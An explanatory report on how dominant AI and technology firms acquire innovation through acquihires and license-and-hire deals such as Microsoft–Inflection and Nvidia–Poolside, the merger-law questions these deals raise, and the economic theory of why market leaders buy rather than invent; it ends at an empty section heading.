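# Can dominant AI and platform firms keep innovating by acquiring talent instead of doing their own research?

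## What counts as buying innovation rather than doing research?

Technology companies develop new products and methods in their own laboratories, but they also get them from outside by hiring researchers away from rivals, buying startups, licensing technology and forming partnerships. Most large firms do several of these at once. Interest in the practice grew in 2024 and 2025, when Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta each spent heavily to bring in the founders and leading staff of AI startups. Economists and regulators still disagree about the effects, and it is unclear whether a market leader can stay inventive mainly by bringing in talent, with little research of its own.

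An incumbent, or dominant firm, is a company that already leads its market and has profits there to protect. An entrant is a new company trying to take its place. When entrants win, economists call it creative destruction, a term usually traced to Joseph Schumpeter's 1942 book *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy*. Schumpeter called it "the essential fact about capitalism" (Fortune, 2025). Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for a mathematical model of the process. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2025), which awards the prize, explains that when a new and better product enters the market, the companies selling the older one lose out. It also warns that established companies will block innovation if nobody manages this conflict. In a Harvard Griffin GSAS profile, Aghion describes a world in which new entrants and new talents constantly challenge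 incumbents. Incumbents can also respond by buying talent, trying to employ the people who would otherwise have displaced them.

### The routes to a new capability

A firm that wants to do something it cannot yet do has roughly six ways of getting there.

- Internal research is work on new knowledge or methods by a firm's own long-standing staff, as distinct from developing products. Researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the neural-network design beneath nearly all current language models, in 2017.
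- Ordinary hiring means recruiting people one at a time, with a separate negotiation for each. Meta recruited researchers from OpenAI this way in the summer of 2025. The new employer gets what its recruits know, but no claim on their old employer's software or patents.
- An acquihire is the purchase of a company mainly to employ its staff. Benkert, Letina and Liu (2023), in *Startup Acquisitions*, give the example of Drop.io, a file-sharing service that *Time* magazine had listed among the 50 best websites. Facebook bought it in 2010, promptly shut it down and gave its chief executive, Sam Lessin, a new role.
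- In a license-and-hire deal, also called a reverse acquihire, a firm hires a startup's key people and pays to license its technology without buying the company. In August 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia was paying the AI startup Poolside $6 billion to license its model-building software and hire 109 of its staff, according to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory*. A letter about the deal insisted that it was not an acquisition.
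- A firm can buy a whole company because it wants the product. Google got the Android operating system by buying a startup with fewer than ten employees. The startup was close to shutting down at the time, as Caminade, Kirk Fair and colleagues (2025), in *Acquihires in the Technology Sector*, note.
- In a partnership, the outside laboratory stays outside. In a joint statement with Apple, Google (2026) announced that Apple would base the next generation of its foundation models, the general-purpose models behind its AI features, on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology. Apple had concluded that Google's technology was the most capable foundation available.

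The boundaries between these routes depend partly on motive, which outsiders can seldom observe. Facebook ended Drop.io's service, so the deal resembles a killer acquisition, in which a firm buys a company to end a project that would have competed with its own business. Benkert and colleagues distinguish the two because Facebook's aim was to hire. Mark Zuckerberg described the company's policy in those years similarly: "We buy companies to get excellent people." *Reverse Acquihires in AI* (Haekens, 2026) quotes the remark as an early statement of a strategy that large technology firms have since extended to AI. But a buyer has reason to say it wanted to hire people rather than end a competing project.

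The size of a deal also does not show whether the buyer wanted the company's staff or its product. Benkert and colleagues cite a US Federal Trade Commission review of acquisitions that Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Microsoft made between 2010 and 2019 without having to notify the authorities in advance. About 65% cost less than $25 million, and more than half involved companies with fewer than ten employees. The buyer of such a small company may want the staff, the product or both. The review left out deals that the firms had to report, which tend to be large, so its figures describe only the smaller acquisitions.

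Some deals combine several routes. In October 2026 Apple reached an agreement with Ascend.io, a data-engineering company that was winding down. The agreement covered job offers, a non-exclusive license and patents. Levytam (2026) calls the deal an acquisition in the headline, *Apple Acquires AI Data Engineering Startup Ascend.io*, but its terms look more like a license-and-hire deal with patents added.

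### Why "buy or build" is not a clean choice

Most of the people a technology firm acquires go to work in its laboratories. *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection*, a 2024 decision by the Competition and Markets Authority, Britain's merger regulator, describes how this happens. In March 2024 Microsoft hired almost all the staff of Inflection, a startup that built its own AI models and a chatbot called Pi, and took a non-exclusive licence to the company's intellectual property. The regulator had to decide whether this amounted to a merger, since Inflection remained a separate company.

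The CMA decided that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team fell under merger law. It reasoned that AI technology quickly becomes obsolete without further development, so the development team is the core of any business that makes models or chatbots. A team with the relevant know-how could therefore fall under merger law even if no other assets came with it. In this case, the staff and the licence together allowed the former Inflection team to continue its earlier plans for consumer products inside Microsoft AI, which was led by Inflection's co-founder Mustafa Suleyman. Former Inflection people made up much of Microsoft AI's staff, according to Thurrott's *UK CMA OKs Microsoft's Hiring of Inflection Team*, a technology news report. What the team produced in its first month clearly came from outside Microsoft, but after five years most observers would call the same people's work Microsoft's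 own research.

Firms can also buy product companies for their internal AI laboratories. In November, *Meta buys Conductor, the AI coding app that runs agents in parallel* (Dina, 2026) reported that Meta had bought Conductor for its internal AI laboratory, Superintelligence Labs.

People also move in the other direction. The two founders of Character.AI, a chatbot startup, had been engineers at Google and left because they wanted the company to move faster. In 2024 Google licensed the startup's technology and rehired them, along with 30 of its 130 employees, according to Haekens. One of the founders, Noam Shazeer, had co-written the 2017 transformer paper while at Google. The 2024 deal counts as buying talent if it is considered alone, but given his earlier work there, Google was also paying to recover a researcher from its own laboratory.

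The large firms in these examples all have laboratories, so the practical question is where they get new people and ideas. A firm that develops its own researchers hires many of them early, funds years of work that may lead nowhere, and tries to keep those who do well. A firm that hires established researchers waits until people and ideas have proved themselves at a university, rival or startup, then pays more for less uncertainty. It needs other organisations to keep producing people worth hiring, and enough expertise of its own to recognise them.

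Importing people also differs from importing technology in what the firm owns afterwards. A firm that buys a patent owns it and can license it to someone else, but it gets no such property right over employees, as Benkert and colleagues stress. Caminade and colleagues point out that labour, unlike other assets, can leave on its own. A firm that wanted to rely on bought talent for decades would therefore have to keep buying it.

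### New ideas, catching up and staying dominant

A claim that a company "kept innovating" can mean that it produced new ideas, that it caught up with what its rivals could already do, or that it stayed dominant. Firms often achieve one of these without the others. Inflection, for example, caught up technically without gaining a market position. The CMA found that its chatbot was broadly comparable to many competitors in general intelligence and accuracy, but it had a very small share of British visits to chatbot sites and had not managed to sustain user growth. Apple is in nearly the opposite position. Its agreement with Google gives it a more capable model that it did not invent, and it already has the devices and customers it needs to offer that model. Economists call these complementary assets, meaning the things a firm needs besides an idea to profit from it, including users, distribution,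 data and computing power.

Researchers usually measure new ideas by patents. Each patent names its inventors, its owner and a date, so researchers can follow an inventor from one employer to the next and count their patents at each. Many studies also count citations, on the assumption that later inventors cite important patents more often than trivial ones. Patents work tolerably well as a measure in industries such as pharmaceuticals, where firms patent most of their important inventions.

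AI laboratories do not behave like that. WIPO's *Accelerating GenAI patenting activity*, part of a 2026 report by the World Intellectual Property Organization, the UN agency for patents, counts patent families, which group filings for the same invention in different countries. SoftBank, a Japanese group better known for investing in AI than for developing models, ranks first in generative AI with 2,985 families, virtually all filed in 2023. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has 1,083. OpenAI held 35 patent filings in late 2025, mostly for product features such as code generation and text editing rather than the basic design of models. WIPO infers that OpenAI relies chiefly on trade secrets and speed. A ranking by patents would put OpenAI far below China Southern Power Grid, an electricity utility with 622 families.

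Patent data also lag, because patent offices typically publish an application about 18 months after filing. A researcher who changed jobs in June 2025 and filed at once would first appear in the data around the end of 2026, and citations take years longer to accumulate. Patent counts are a poor measure of value too. Only about 9% of the generative-AI patent families published in 2025 had appeared in two or more jurisdictions, which WIPO treats as a sign that the applicant expects to make money from the invention. The share is low partly because Chinese applicants tend to file at home and partly because the patents are new. Studies that use patents to follow inventors in older industries remain useful, but a fall in patenting at an AI laboratory may only mean that its staff have stopped filing.

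Model performance is the natural measure of catching up. Developers and outside testers compare models' scores on a benchmark, a shared set of problems. Scores arrive within days of a release, which is a great advantage over patents. But they lose their meaning once most models get nearly everything right, or when a developer trains a model towards the test. They also don't show why a model improved. Better researchers could be the cause, but so could more compute, the computing power used to train, test and run AI models. In its summary of the International AI Safety Report 2026, the legal blog Inside Privacy lists growth in compute, better algorithms, and larger, higher-quality datasets as drivers of recent progress. A firm that hires fifty researchers and doubles its computing power in the same year cannot easily tell which raised its scores.

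Analysts measure dominance by market share and by survival, meaning whether a firm still leads, or still exists, some years later. Market share depends on what is counted. The CMA measured chatbots by visits to their websites in February 2024, which misses people who use a chatbot through an app or inside other software. It put the combined share of Microsoft and the Inflection business above 25%, with Inflection adding at most five percentage points. It also raised Microsoft's share by including ChatGPT, because Microsoft's 2019 investment had given it influence over OpenAI's policy. Survival is harder to dispute but takes years to observe, and a firm may survive on its complementary assets long after its research has become outdated.

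### Difference-in-differences and event studies

No study directly tests whether buying talent keeps a dominant technology firm on top. Researchers can't assign takeovers at random, and dominant firms are few and nearly all buy talent, so there is no comparison group of similar firms that don't. Economists instead study inventors, startups and research projects, which exist in large numbers, and they often use two related methods.

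Difference-in-differences compares the change in a group affected by an event with the change in a similar, unaffected group. Suppose that inventors at acquired startups went from four patents a year to three after the deal, while similar inventors elsewhere went from four to three and a half. The estimated effect of acquisition is then a loss of half a patent a year. This estimate is valid only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the deal, which may not hold for acquisitions because buyers choose their targets. Inflection was already struggling to win users before Microsoft hired its team, so anyone comparing it with thriving startups would wrongly attribute some of its later decline to the deal.

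Deals also happen in different years, and the standard regression for such data can in principle show a harmful effect when every true effect is beneficial. Hull (2026), in *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, checked how often this matters by re-running 1,430 analyses from 116 economics papers with newer methods. The sign of the estimate changed in 12.0% to 14.9% of comparisons, often because of statistical noise. He estimates a 0.7% to 2.4% chance of a statistically significant result with the wrong sign. An older acquisition study is therefore not suspect just because it used the older regression. It could still be wrong if its two groups were not moving in parallel, which Hull did not test.

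An event study makes the same comparison for each period before and after the event, usually in a plot. If the gap between the groups is steady for years and then shifts when the deal closes, the deal is a plausible cause. If the gap was already widening, something else was probably widening it. *Interpreting Event-Studies from Recent Difference-in-Differences Methods* (Roth, 2024) shows that software can create a misleading break in these plots. In simulated data where the event had no effect and one group drifted upwards throughout, the traditional method correctly produced a straight line. The default settings of two popular newer software packages produced a kink or a jump at the date of the event, because they used different baselines for the periods before and after it. A sudden break at the date of an acquisition is therefore good evidence only if the periods on both sides are measured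 against the same baseline.

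## How do talent deals in AI work?

In a license-and-hire deal, a large firm signs several contracts with a startup at about the same time. The firm offers jobs, pays for a licence, and settles any legal claims over the hiring. The startup usually keeps the same shareholders. *The Rise of the Pracquisition* (Hutchinson, 2026) calls such a deal a "pracquisition" because it is practically an acquisition.

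### Microsoft and Inflection, contract by contract

Microsoft's deal with Inflection in March 2024 is unusually well documented, because the CMA listed the contracts in its decision. Microsoft offered jobs to nearly all of Inflection's roughly seventy staff, and to one person who had an offer from Inflection but had not joined. Karén Simonyan, who had founded Inflection with Mustafa Suleyman, became chief scientist of Microsoft AI.

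The licence covered Inflection's intellectual property as of the date of the agreement. Microsoft could therefore use what the team had already built, and as the team's new employer it could expect to own what they built next. Because the licence was non-exclusive, Inflection could keep using the technology and license it to other customers.

In a separate agreement, Inflection and its shareholders gave up any claims against Microsoft for soliciting and hiring the staff. The CMA removed the prices from its published decision, but *When a Mass Resignation Becomes a Merger*, a 2026 law review article by Fridman, divides the reported total of $650 million into $620 million for the licence and $30 million for the agreement not to sue.

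Two further agreements helped Inflection keep operating. Microsoft raised the limit on a line of credit it had already given the startup and removed restrictions on how Inflection could spend the money. It also promised that a team of former Inflection employees would provide engineering support for a transition period.

Inflection used Microsoft's payment to pay off its investors, according to Fridman. Hutchinson quotes an estimate that the first group of investors would get back 1.5 times their $225 million, and the second group 1.1 times their $1.3 billion. Those payments would total nearly $1.8 billion, far more than Microsoft's $650 million. Inflection may also have returned unspent cash, but the estimate is uncertain because the company has not published the exact payments. Even if the estimate is right, the investors had hoped for much more when they valued Inflection at $4 billion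 in 2023.

Inflection appointed a new chief executive, Sean White, on the day Microsoft announced the deal. Only two employees stayed, according to Haekens. The company shifted its focus from consumers to businesses and offered its latest model through licensing partnerships and Microsoft's cloud service. Its chatbot, Pi, stayed online, but in August 2024 Inflection announced a cap on messages.

Microsoft told the CMA that buying all of Inflection was not an option because it would bring no material synergies. Microsoft said it already had a chatbot, Copilot, and did not want Inflection's chatbot, Pi, or Pi's users, or another trademark. The CMA found that Microsoft's internal documents supported this explanation "to an extent", but that some also indicated other motives, which the CMA redacted.

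### What buyers have paid

Other large technology firms soon signed similar deals. Most prices come from journalists' sources because the companies often disclose little. When Character.AI announced its agreement with Google, Reuters' *Google signs licencing deal with Character.AI* (2024) said the amount was undisclosed. The *Wall Street Journal* reported a figure of $2.7 billion the following month. Groq, a chip designer, announced in December 2025 that it had licensed its technology to Nvidia and that its founder, Jonathan Ross, would move there. CNBC put the price at about $20 billion.

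Google has closed a deal with Mechanize, a startup that builds simulated environments and tests for AI coding systems, but the final price is unclear. In August 2026, SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) reported that the two companies were in talks. The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* cautioned that the reported $1.5 billion was the value of the whole arrangement, possibly including salaries and payments to investors, and not a purchase price. On September 12, IT之家's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026), a Chinese news report relaying Business Insider, said that Google had completed the deal and that co-founder Tamay Besiroglu and more than ten engineers had moved to Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, but it gave no final price.

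| Buyer and startup | Date | Reported price | People who moved | Structure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, Inflection | March 2024 | $650 million | Nearly all of about 70 staff | Non-exclusive licence, hiring, agreement not to sue | CMA; Fridman |
| Amazon, Adept | June 2024 | At least $330 million, including $25 million for the licence | Founders and about two-thirds of staff | Licence and hiring | Haekens |
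| Google, Character.AI | August 2024 | $2.7 billion | Both founders and 30 of 130 staff | Non-exclusive licence and hiring | Haekens |
| Meta, Scale AI | June 2025 | $14 billion | Chief executive and some senior technical staff | 49% stake and hiring | Fridman |
| Google, Windsurf | July 2025 | $2.4 billion | Chief executive and other key staff | Non-exclusive licence and hiring | Fridman |
| Nvidia, Groq | December 2025 | About $20 billion | Founder and other senior staff | Non-exclusive licence and hiring | Groq; CNBC |
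| Nvidia, Poolside | August 2026 | $6 billion | 109 staff | Licence and hiring | Dina |
| Google, Mechanize | Completed by September 2026 | $1.5 billion discussed; final price unclear | One co-founder and more than ten engineers | Licence and hiring | IT之家; SiliconANGLE |

Dividing the price by the number of people gives about $9 million per person for Inflection and $55 million for Poolside. These figures are not salaries, because the money also pays for technology and much of it goes to investors.

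Meta's deal with Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, differs from the others because Meta bought nearly half of Scale's shares. Hutchinson considers this friendlier to the existing investors, since they and Meta both gain if Scale does well. Other deals are much smaller. In May 2026 Google DeepMind agreed to pay about $100 million to license technology from Contextual AI and hire more than 20 of its researchers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google Hires Staff From AI Startup Contextual In Licensing Deal* (2026).

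Even $100 million is large by the standards of the previous decade. The Federal Trade Commission's review of five technology firms, published in 2021, covered 616 deals worth at least $1 million each, and most cost less than $25 million. Of the companies whose age was known, about 39% were less than five years old. More than three-quarters of the deals included non-compete clauses, which bar founders or key employees from working for a competitor for some time. The five firms were therefore already buying many small, young companies before the AI boom, and the recent deals differ mainly in price and legal form.

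### Why pay the shareholders at all?

A firm that wants a startup's engineers could offer them higher pay. Employees are free to resign, and California, home to many of these startups, does not enforce most non-compete clauses. The firm would then owe the startup's investors nothing. In a 2013 article, *Acqui-hiring*, American law professors John Coyle and Gregg Polsky tried to explain why buyers so often paid for the whole company instead.

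Coyle and Polsky, as Hutchinson summarises them, argue that founders sold their startups instead of quitting mainly because of reputation and social norms. Founders in Silicon Valley gained more prestige from selling a startup to a leading technology company than from quitting to join it. They also wanted their investors to feel fairly treated, and a sale avoided a quarrel with them. Venture capitalists fund many startups, so a founder who walked out on one group of them might struggle to raise money for the next company. Coyle and Polsky add a tax reason, which is that the money engineers received for their shares was taxed as capital gains instead of pay.

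A buyer that takes a whole team also gets people who are used to working together, and it avoids disputes over non-compete clauses and trade secrets. Haekens cites research showing that companies were more likely to become takeover targets when non-compete clauses restricted their employees. This suggests that buyers are responding to legal obstacles to poaching as well as to norms. Some economists also explain these deals as a way to hold down wages by buying a rival employer.

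License-and-hire deals keep part of the older custom. Directors owe legal duties to their shareholders, so investors might sue a board that let the founders take jobs elsewhere while the company lost its value. Hutchinson argues that the licence fee buys off such claims, because the board can describe the deal as a genuine sale of rights to technology. In the Character.AI deal, the licence seems to have mattered less than the people. Google's AI staff told the *Wall Street Journal* they did not know what Google would do with the technology. The licence may matter more in chip deals. In September 2025 Nvidia spent over $900 million to hire Enfabrica's chief executive and other staff and to license its chip-networking technology, which is close to Nvidia's own business.

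The two kinds of deal divide the money differently. In an acquihire, the buyer pays shareholders in proportion to their shares, whether or not it hires them. In a license-and-hire deal, the people who move can negotiate large pay packages, while everyone else depends on what the startup does with the license fee. Investors who bought in late usually do worst, because they bought near the company's peak valuation.

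Investors' returns have varied widely. Character.AI's investors received about 2.5 times their money, according to an estimate quoted by Hutchinson. Accel, an early investor in Scale AI, expected $2.5 billion, according to Fridman. Windsurf's investors reportedly kept their shares and received cash from the licence fee, according to StartupTalky's *Google Taps Windsurf Talent to Supercharge AI Push*. Hutchinson reports that Adept's investors got back the $414 million they had put in, while Haekens says only that they would recover some of it.

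Investors can ask for protection when they next fund a startup. Hutchinson suggests giving investors a veto over any deal that has the effect of a sale, or a right to start an auction if a buyer proposes to hire the team. She also suggests giving them a share of the founders' future income, as Hollywood talent agents have. If such terms became common, license-and-hire deals would cost buyers more or take longer, making them somewhat less appealing.

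### What happens to the staff who stay

Employees the buyer does not hire have less protection than investors. Many startup workers accept lower pay in return for shares, expecting a payout if the company is sold or goes public. In a license-and-hire deal, the company does neither, and Fridman writes that their shares often become worthless.

The companies left behind have fared differently. Character.AI used part of Google's money to give its remaining employees cash and shares in the restructured company. They now own and run it, though it no longer trains its own models because it cannot afford to, according to Haekens. At Windsurf, the 250 people who remained had no leadership until another AI startup, Cognition, bought the company. Scale AI cut 200 jobs the month after Meta's investment. Adept had four employees left by August 2025.

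These results depend largely on what the founders and the buyer agree to, because the law does not require them to share the proceeds with staff, as they would have to in a sale. Engineers deciding whether to join a startup have to consider the risk that they will not get a share. Fridman expects this risk to make it harder for startups to recruit, but offers no data on whether it has.

### Why the deals often escape merger review

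In the United States, the Hart–Scott–Rodino Act of 1976 requires companies to notify the authorities before a sufficiently large purchase of shares or assets, then wait up to 30 days, or longer if there is an investigation. The price of the Inflection deal was far above the threshold, but neither Microsoft nor Inflection filed a notice. Microsoft had not bought Inflection's shares, and employees are not property that a company can sell. American practice has also long treated exclusive licences, but not non-exclusive ones, as purchases of assets. Hutchinson points out that a startup can rarely make much use of its right to license the technology to others once the engineers who built it have left.

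Accounting rules widen the gap. Fridman explains that American regulators usually measure the size of an asset purchase by standard accounting principles, which mostly cover tangible assets such as land and machinery. But an AI startup's most valuable assets are its know-how and people. Across all American acquisitions in 2019, buyers acquired nearly eight times as much in intangible assets as in tangible ones.

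A buyer saves a lot of time by avoiding merger review. Significant merger investigations in the United States take nearly a year on average, Hutchinson notes, and the result is uncertain. Penguin Random House agreed to buy Simon & Schuster, a rival publisher, for $2.2 billion in 2020, but a court blocked the purchase almost two years later, and Penguin had to pay a $200 million break-up fee. AI models become outdated in much less time than that. According to Haekens, people involved in the AI deals told the *New York Times* that they wanted both to get ahead in AI and to avoid regulators.

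The law forbids companies from structuring a deal to avoid notification. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) says it will judge such a deal by its substance rather than its form. In 2019 Canon and Toshiba agreed to pay $5 million to settle a case of this kind. Toshiba had sold the voting shares of a subsidiary to a third party for $900 and a single non-voting share to Canon for $6 billion. The FTC has brought few such cases and most ended in settlements, so courts have said little about how far the rule extends. Fridman thinks buyers who rely on the license-and-hire structure are taking a gamble they may well lose.

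### How the authorities have responded

The CMA's own staff identified the Inflection deal for investigation, and the agency opened a formal inquiry in July 2024, about four months after the deal was announced. It could treat the deal as a merger because the test in British law is whether two "enterprises" have ceased to be distinct, and an enterprise can be part of a business's activities rather than a whole company.

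The CMA nevertheless cleared the Inflection deal in September 2024. Competitors did not see Inflection as a serious threat, and the CMA found that they could easily copy the features it was developing. Inflection's business service was at an early stage, and no potential customer who had looked at it identified anything that made it more attractive than established rivals.

Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, similarly decided in November 2024 that hiring nearly all of a company's staff, together with a licence and financing, could amount to a merger. But it could not review the Inflection deal, because German rules for high-priced deals apply only if the target has substantial operations in Germany, and Inflection did not.

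The European Commission also considered the Inflection deal a merger. EU merger law covers any lasting change of control over all or part of a business, including a change made by contract. Haekens explains that assets count as part of a business only if they have a market presence with clearly attributable turnover, which can be hard to show for a young startup. The EU's ordinary thresholds for reviewing mergers also depend on turnover, so seven member states had asked the Commission to take the case. In September 2024 the EU's highest court ruled in a case about the biotechnology companies Illumina and Grail that the Commission could not accept such requests from countries that lacked the power to review a deal themselves. The seven states withdrew their requests and the Commission dropped the matter.

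The FTC opened inquiries into the Inflection and Adept deals in 2024. It had published no finding on Inflection by May 2026, according to Fridman, and Hutchinson says both inquiries appear to have stalled since the change of president in 2025. American firms have continued to sign such deals, including Nvidia's with Poolside.

### Should talent deals count as mergers?

The main argument for treating these deals as mergers is that they can have the same effect on competition. Fridman argues that after a license-and-hire deal, the startup still exists legally but has lost the people who made it a competitor. Few researchers know how to build the most advanced AI models, so a firm that hires a whole team also leaves fewer people for new companies to recruit. Fridman wants American regulators to treat know-how and business information as assets under the existing merger notification law. Regulators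 could then examine a deal before it closed, when it would be more practical to block, because no authority can easily order staff back to their old jobs once they have moved.

The argument against stricter control of talent deals is that hiring is normally a form of competition. When Google and Microsoft bid for the same engineers, pay rises and people can move to where they are most useful. A larger firm may also give a team computing power and customers it could not get alone. Some startups would have failed anyway, and Haekens, who favours stricter control, accepts that acquiring the staff of a company about to be liquidated does not harm competition or innovation. A rule that delayed such deals could leave employees and investors with less.

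Part of the disagreement is about whether the startups were successful. Fridman writes that the buyers all targeted successful companies, and describes Inflection as a rising star with over a million users. The CMA found that Inflection could not sustain its user numbers, and this is better evidence because the CMA had access to internal documents and evidence from competitors. The finding weakens the claim that Microsoft removed a strong rival, but it does not show that the other startups were equally weak. OpenAI, for example, had tried to buy Windsurf at a valuation of $3 billion shortly before Google hired Windsurf's leaders.

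Hiring is also difficult to distinguish from a merger. Fridman proposes that regulators look at the price, the number of people who move, and whether the buyer takes over the startup's earlier work. The Inflection deal would count as a merger on all three criteria. Google's deal with Contextual AI is harder to classify because Google paid much less and hired just over 20 researchers. Meta's recruitment from OpenAI in 2025 would probably fall outside the proposed rule, even if the people Meta hired one at a time were equally valuable, because OpenAI carried on with its own work. A firm could therefore avoid the rule by going back to ordinary poaching, without paying the startup's investors or remaining staff.

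## Why would a market leader buy an idea instead of inventing it?

Firms with their own laboratories still buy startups, and economists explain this partly by the profits a market leader already earns. Those profits reduce what the leader gains by inventing a replacement for its own product. They also give it a reason to pay heavily to keep an entrant from getting that replacement.

### Why a secure leader gains little from inventing

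Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) compares what a cost-saving invention is worth to a monopolist and to an inventor in a competitive industry. A monopolist that earns P before the invention and P′ afterwards gains only P′ − P. An inventor with no existing profits gains all of P′ if the invention is good enough to make the old method irrelevant. The difference is P, the profit the monopolist was already earning. Arrow called existing monopoly power a "strong disincentive to further innovation", and economists now call this the replacement effect.

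The monopolist also gains less from small improvements. An inventor who lowers costs slightly still has to compete with the old method, so it cannot earn as much as P′. But a monopolist keeps its price high by selling less, so it saves money on fewer units. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, a monopolist sells half as much as a competitive industry would, so a tiny cost saving is worth about half as much to it.

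Arrow defined monopoly strictly, as a market where only the monopolist can invent and no other firm can enter. He regarded a leader that newcomers could displace as closer to a competitive firm, so his result applies best to leaders that don't expect to be displaced.

### Why a threatened leader outbids an entrant

Suppose a leader earns 100 from its current product, and somebody could develop a new product that competes with it. The table shows what each firm would earn, before the cost of developing or buying the new product.

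| Who owns the new product | Leader earns | Entrant earns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| The leader | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| The entrant | 45 | 50 | 95 |

If the leader expects no entrant, it gains 20 from having the product, so it would spend at most 20 on developing it. If it expects an entrant to own the product otherwise, it would pay up to 75, the difference between earning 120 with the product and 45 without it. The entrant would sell for anything over 50, so both firms benefit from a sale at any price between 50 and 75.

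Richard Gilbert and David Newbery published this result in 1982, using a model in which a monopolist and a newcomer compete for a patent. Gilbert (2006) explains in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* that the monopolist can bid more because competition reduces the industry's total profit, which falls from 120 to 95 in the example. Some of the extra 25 can come from higher prices, at customers' expense. The monopolist's advantage disappears if the new product makes the old one worthless. If the entrant won the patent, it would then earn 120 and the leader nothing, so each would bid up to 120.

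Gilbert and Newbery's monopolist, however, outspends the newcomer on research and gets the patent first, rather than buying a startup. A threat from an entrant therefore explains why a leader wants to own the new product, but not why it would buy the product instead of inventing it.

Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, helps to explain why a leader would buy. He pointed out that Gilbert and Newbery had implicitly assumed that the winner of a patent race could not sell its patent. Suppose that a new product would cost a startup 30 to develop and the leader 70. If the patent can't be sold, the leader will still spend the 70, because losing the product would cost it 75. If the patent can be sold, the leader does better to let the startup develop the product and then pay 60 for the patent. The startup also gains, since it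 would have earned only 50 by competing. Salant concluded that a more efficient entrant would always win the patent race, and that one firm would still end up with the monopoly. But he saw no more reason to expect the leader to buy the entrant's patent than the reverse.

Uncertainty gives the leader another reason to leave some inventions to others. Gilbert describes a 1983 model by Jennifer Reinganum in which research spending makes a discovery more likely but doesn't guarantee it. When the invention would make the old technology irrelevant, the monopolist invests less than its challenger, because success would replace profits it might otherwise have kept for some time. When the old technology remains a close substitute, the monopolist may invest more than twice as much as the challenger. A leader may therefore invest heavily in improvements but neglect the inventions most likely to displace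 it.

Arrow's comparison is less reliable for new products than for cost savings, because a leader can sell the old and new products to different customers. If it could earn 160 this way instead of 120, developing the new product unprompted would be worth 60 to it, more than the 50 an entrant would earn. *Product Innovation Incentives* models a market in which customers prefer different products. In that model, a monopolist gains more from innovating than a firm that would have to compete with the old product, but only if the new product is better. A software company that can sell basic and premium versions may therefore have more reason to invent than Arrow's argument suggests.

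### When users and distribution make an idea more valuable

A large firm may also earn more from an idea than its inventor could, even when the idea threatens none of the firm's products. In *Capturing Value from Technological Innovation*, a revised version of his 1986 article, Teece asks why inventors often earn less than the companies that follow them. One of his examples is EMI, a British record and film company that developed the CAT scanner, which produces cross-sectional X-ray images of the body. Hospitals needed training and servicing as well as a scanner, and EMI had little experience of providing either. It lost the market to competitors such as General Electric and left the business within about a decade.

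Teece argues that when competitors can easily copy an invention, much of the profit goes to whoever owns the complementary assets. Suppose a startup's coding tool would earn 10 on its own but 30 if a leader offered it to existing customers. Both would gain from a sale at any price between 10 and 30, even if the sale removed no competitor. Outsiders would find it hard to tell this purchase from a defensive one, because in both cases the leader pays more than the startup could have earned alone.

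Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj (2025) apply Teece's argument to generative AI and expect tight control of complementary assets to produce a concentrated market. The economist Joshua Gans agrees that developers will struggle to keep foundation models exclusive, and that the assets to watch are training data and compute. If they are right, a firm with large data centres could let others do much of the inventing and still collect a good share of the profits. Instead of buying the inventor, it could license the technology, as Apple does with Google's models, or rent out its computing power.

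### The advantage of waiting, and its limit

Most attempts to develop something new fail, and a leader that buys can wait to see which succeed. Suppose each attempt costs $6 million and one in ten succeeds. A leader that funded ten projects itself would spend $60 million and get one success on average, but have about a 35% chance of getting none. By waiting, it leaves that risk to startups and their investors.

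Waiting also makes ideas easier to value. Arrow pointed out that a buyer cannot know what a piece of information is worth until it has the information, and by then it has no need to pay. Until then, the buyer may have to judge by what similar ideas were worth in the past. A working product is better evidence. A firm can test a startup's AI model, for instance, without learning how the startup trained it. Arrow also noted that employees take information with them when they change jobs. A firm can therefore gain some of a startup's knowledge by hiring its staff.

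Arrow thought large corporations were better placed than other private investors to bear the risk of research, because a firm with many small projects insures itself. This is an argument for keeping research inside a big firm. But a venture capital fund can also spread its risks, by backing many startups. Shapiro (2012), in *Competition and Innovation*, considers the similar argument that large firms are better able to finance research, and finds it much less important now that venture capital is well developed.

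But investors will fund these attempts only if the returns from the successes cover the losses from the failures. If each startup costs 6 and has a one-in-ten chance of success, a successful one must bring in at least 60. In the earlier example, it could earn only 50 by competing with the leader, so nobody would fund it without the prospect of a sale. The leader would pay up to 75, so a sale price between 60 and 75 would keep investors funding startups.

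The leader negotiates after the startup has spent its money, so it can offer only slightly more than the startup would earn alone, and the startup will still do better to accept. If investors expect this, they will stop funding new attempts. Competing bidders could raise the price, and so could a leader that wanted a reputation for paying well.

A leader with no other rivals might be glad if startups stopped trying. If it buys the product for 60, it has 60 left, but it would have earned 100 if nobody had developed the product. It has a reason to keep startups in business only if it needs their ideas, for example to stay ahead of other large firms. A leader that relies on buying may have nothing to buy later if it negotiates the lowest price it can today.

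In Phillips and Zhdanov's model (*R&D and the Incentives from Merger and Acquisition Activity*, 2013), small firms may do more research when they can sell themselves to larger ones. Large firms may do better to stay out of a research race with small firms, because they can buy the winner. When Phillips and Zhdanov tested the model on data, they found that firms did more research in response to greater demand, competition and merger activity in their industry, and that smaller firms responded more strongly.

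The evidence suggests that a chance of selling encourages small firms to do research. But promising technology can attract both researchers and buyers, which may explain some of the association. The results also do not show how long a large firm can leave research to others before it loses the ability to choose what to buy.

### What changes when several AI leaders compete

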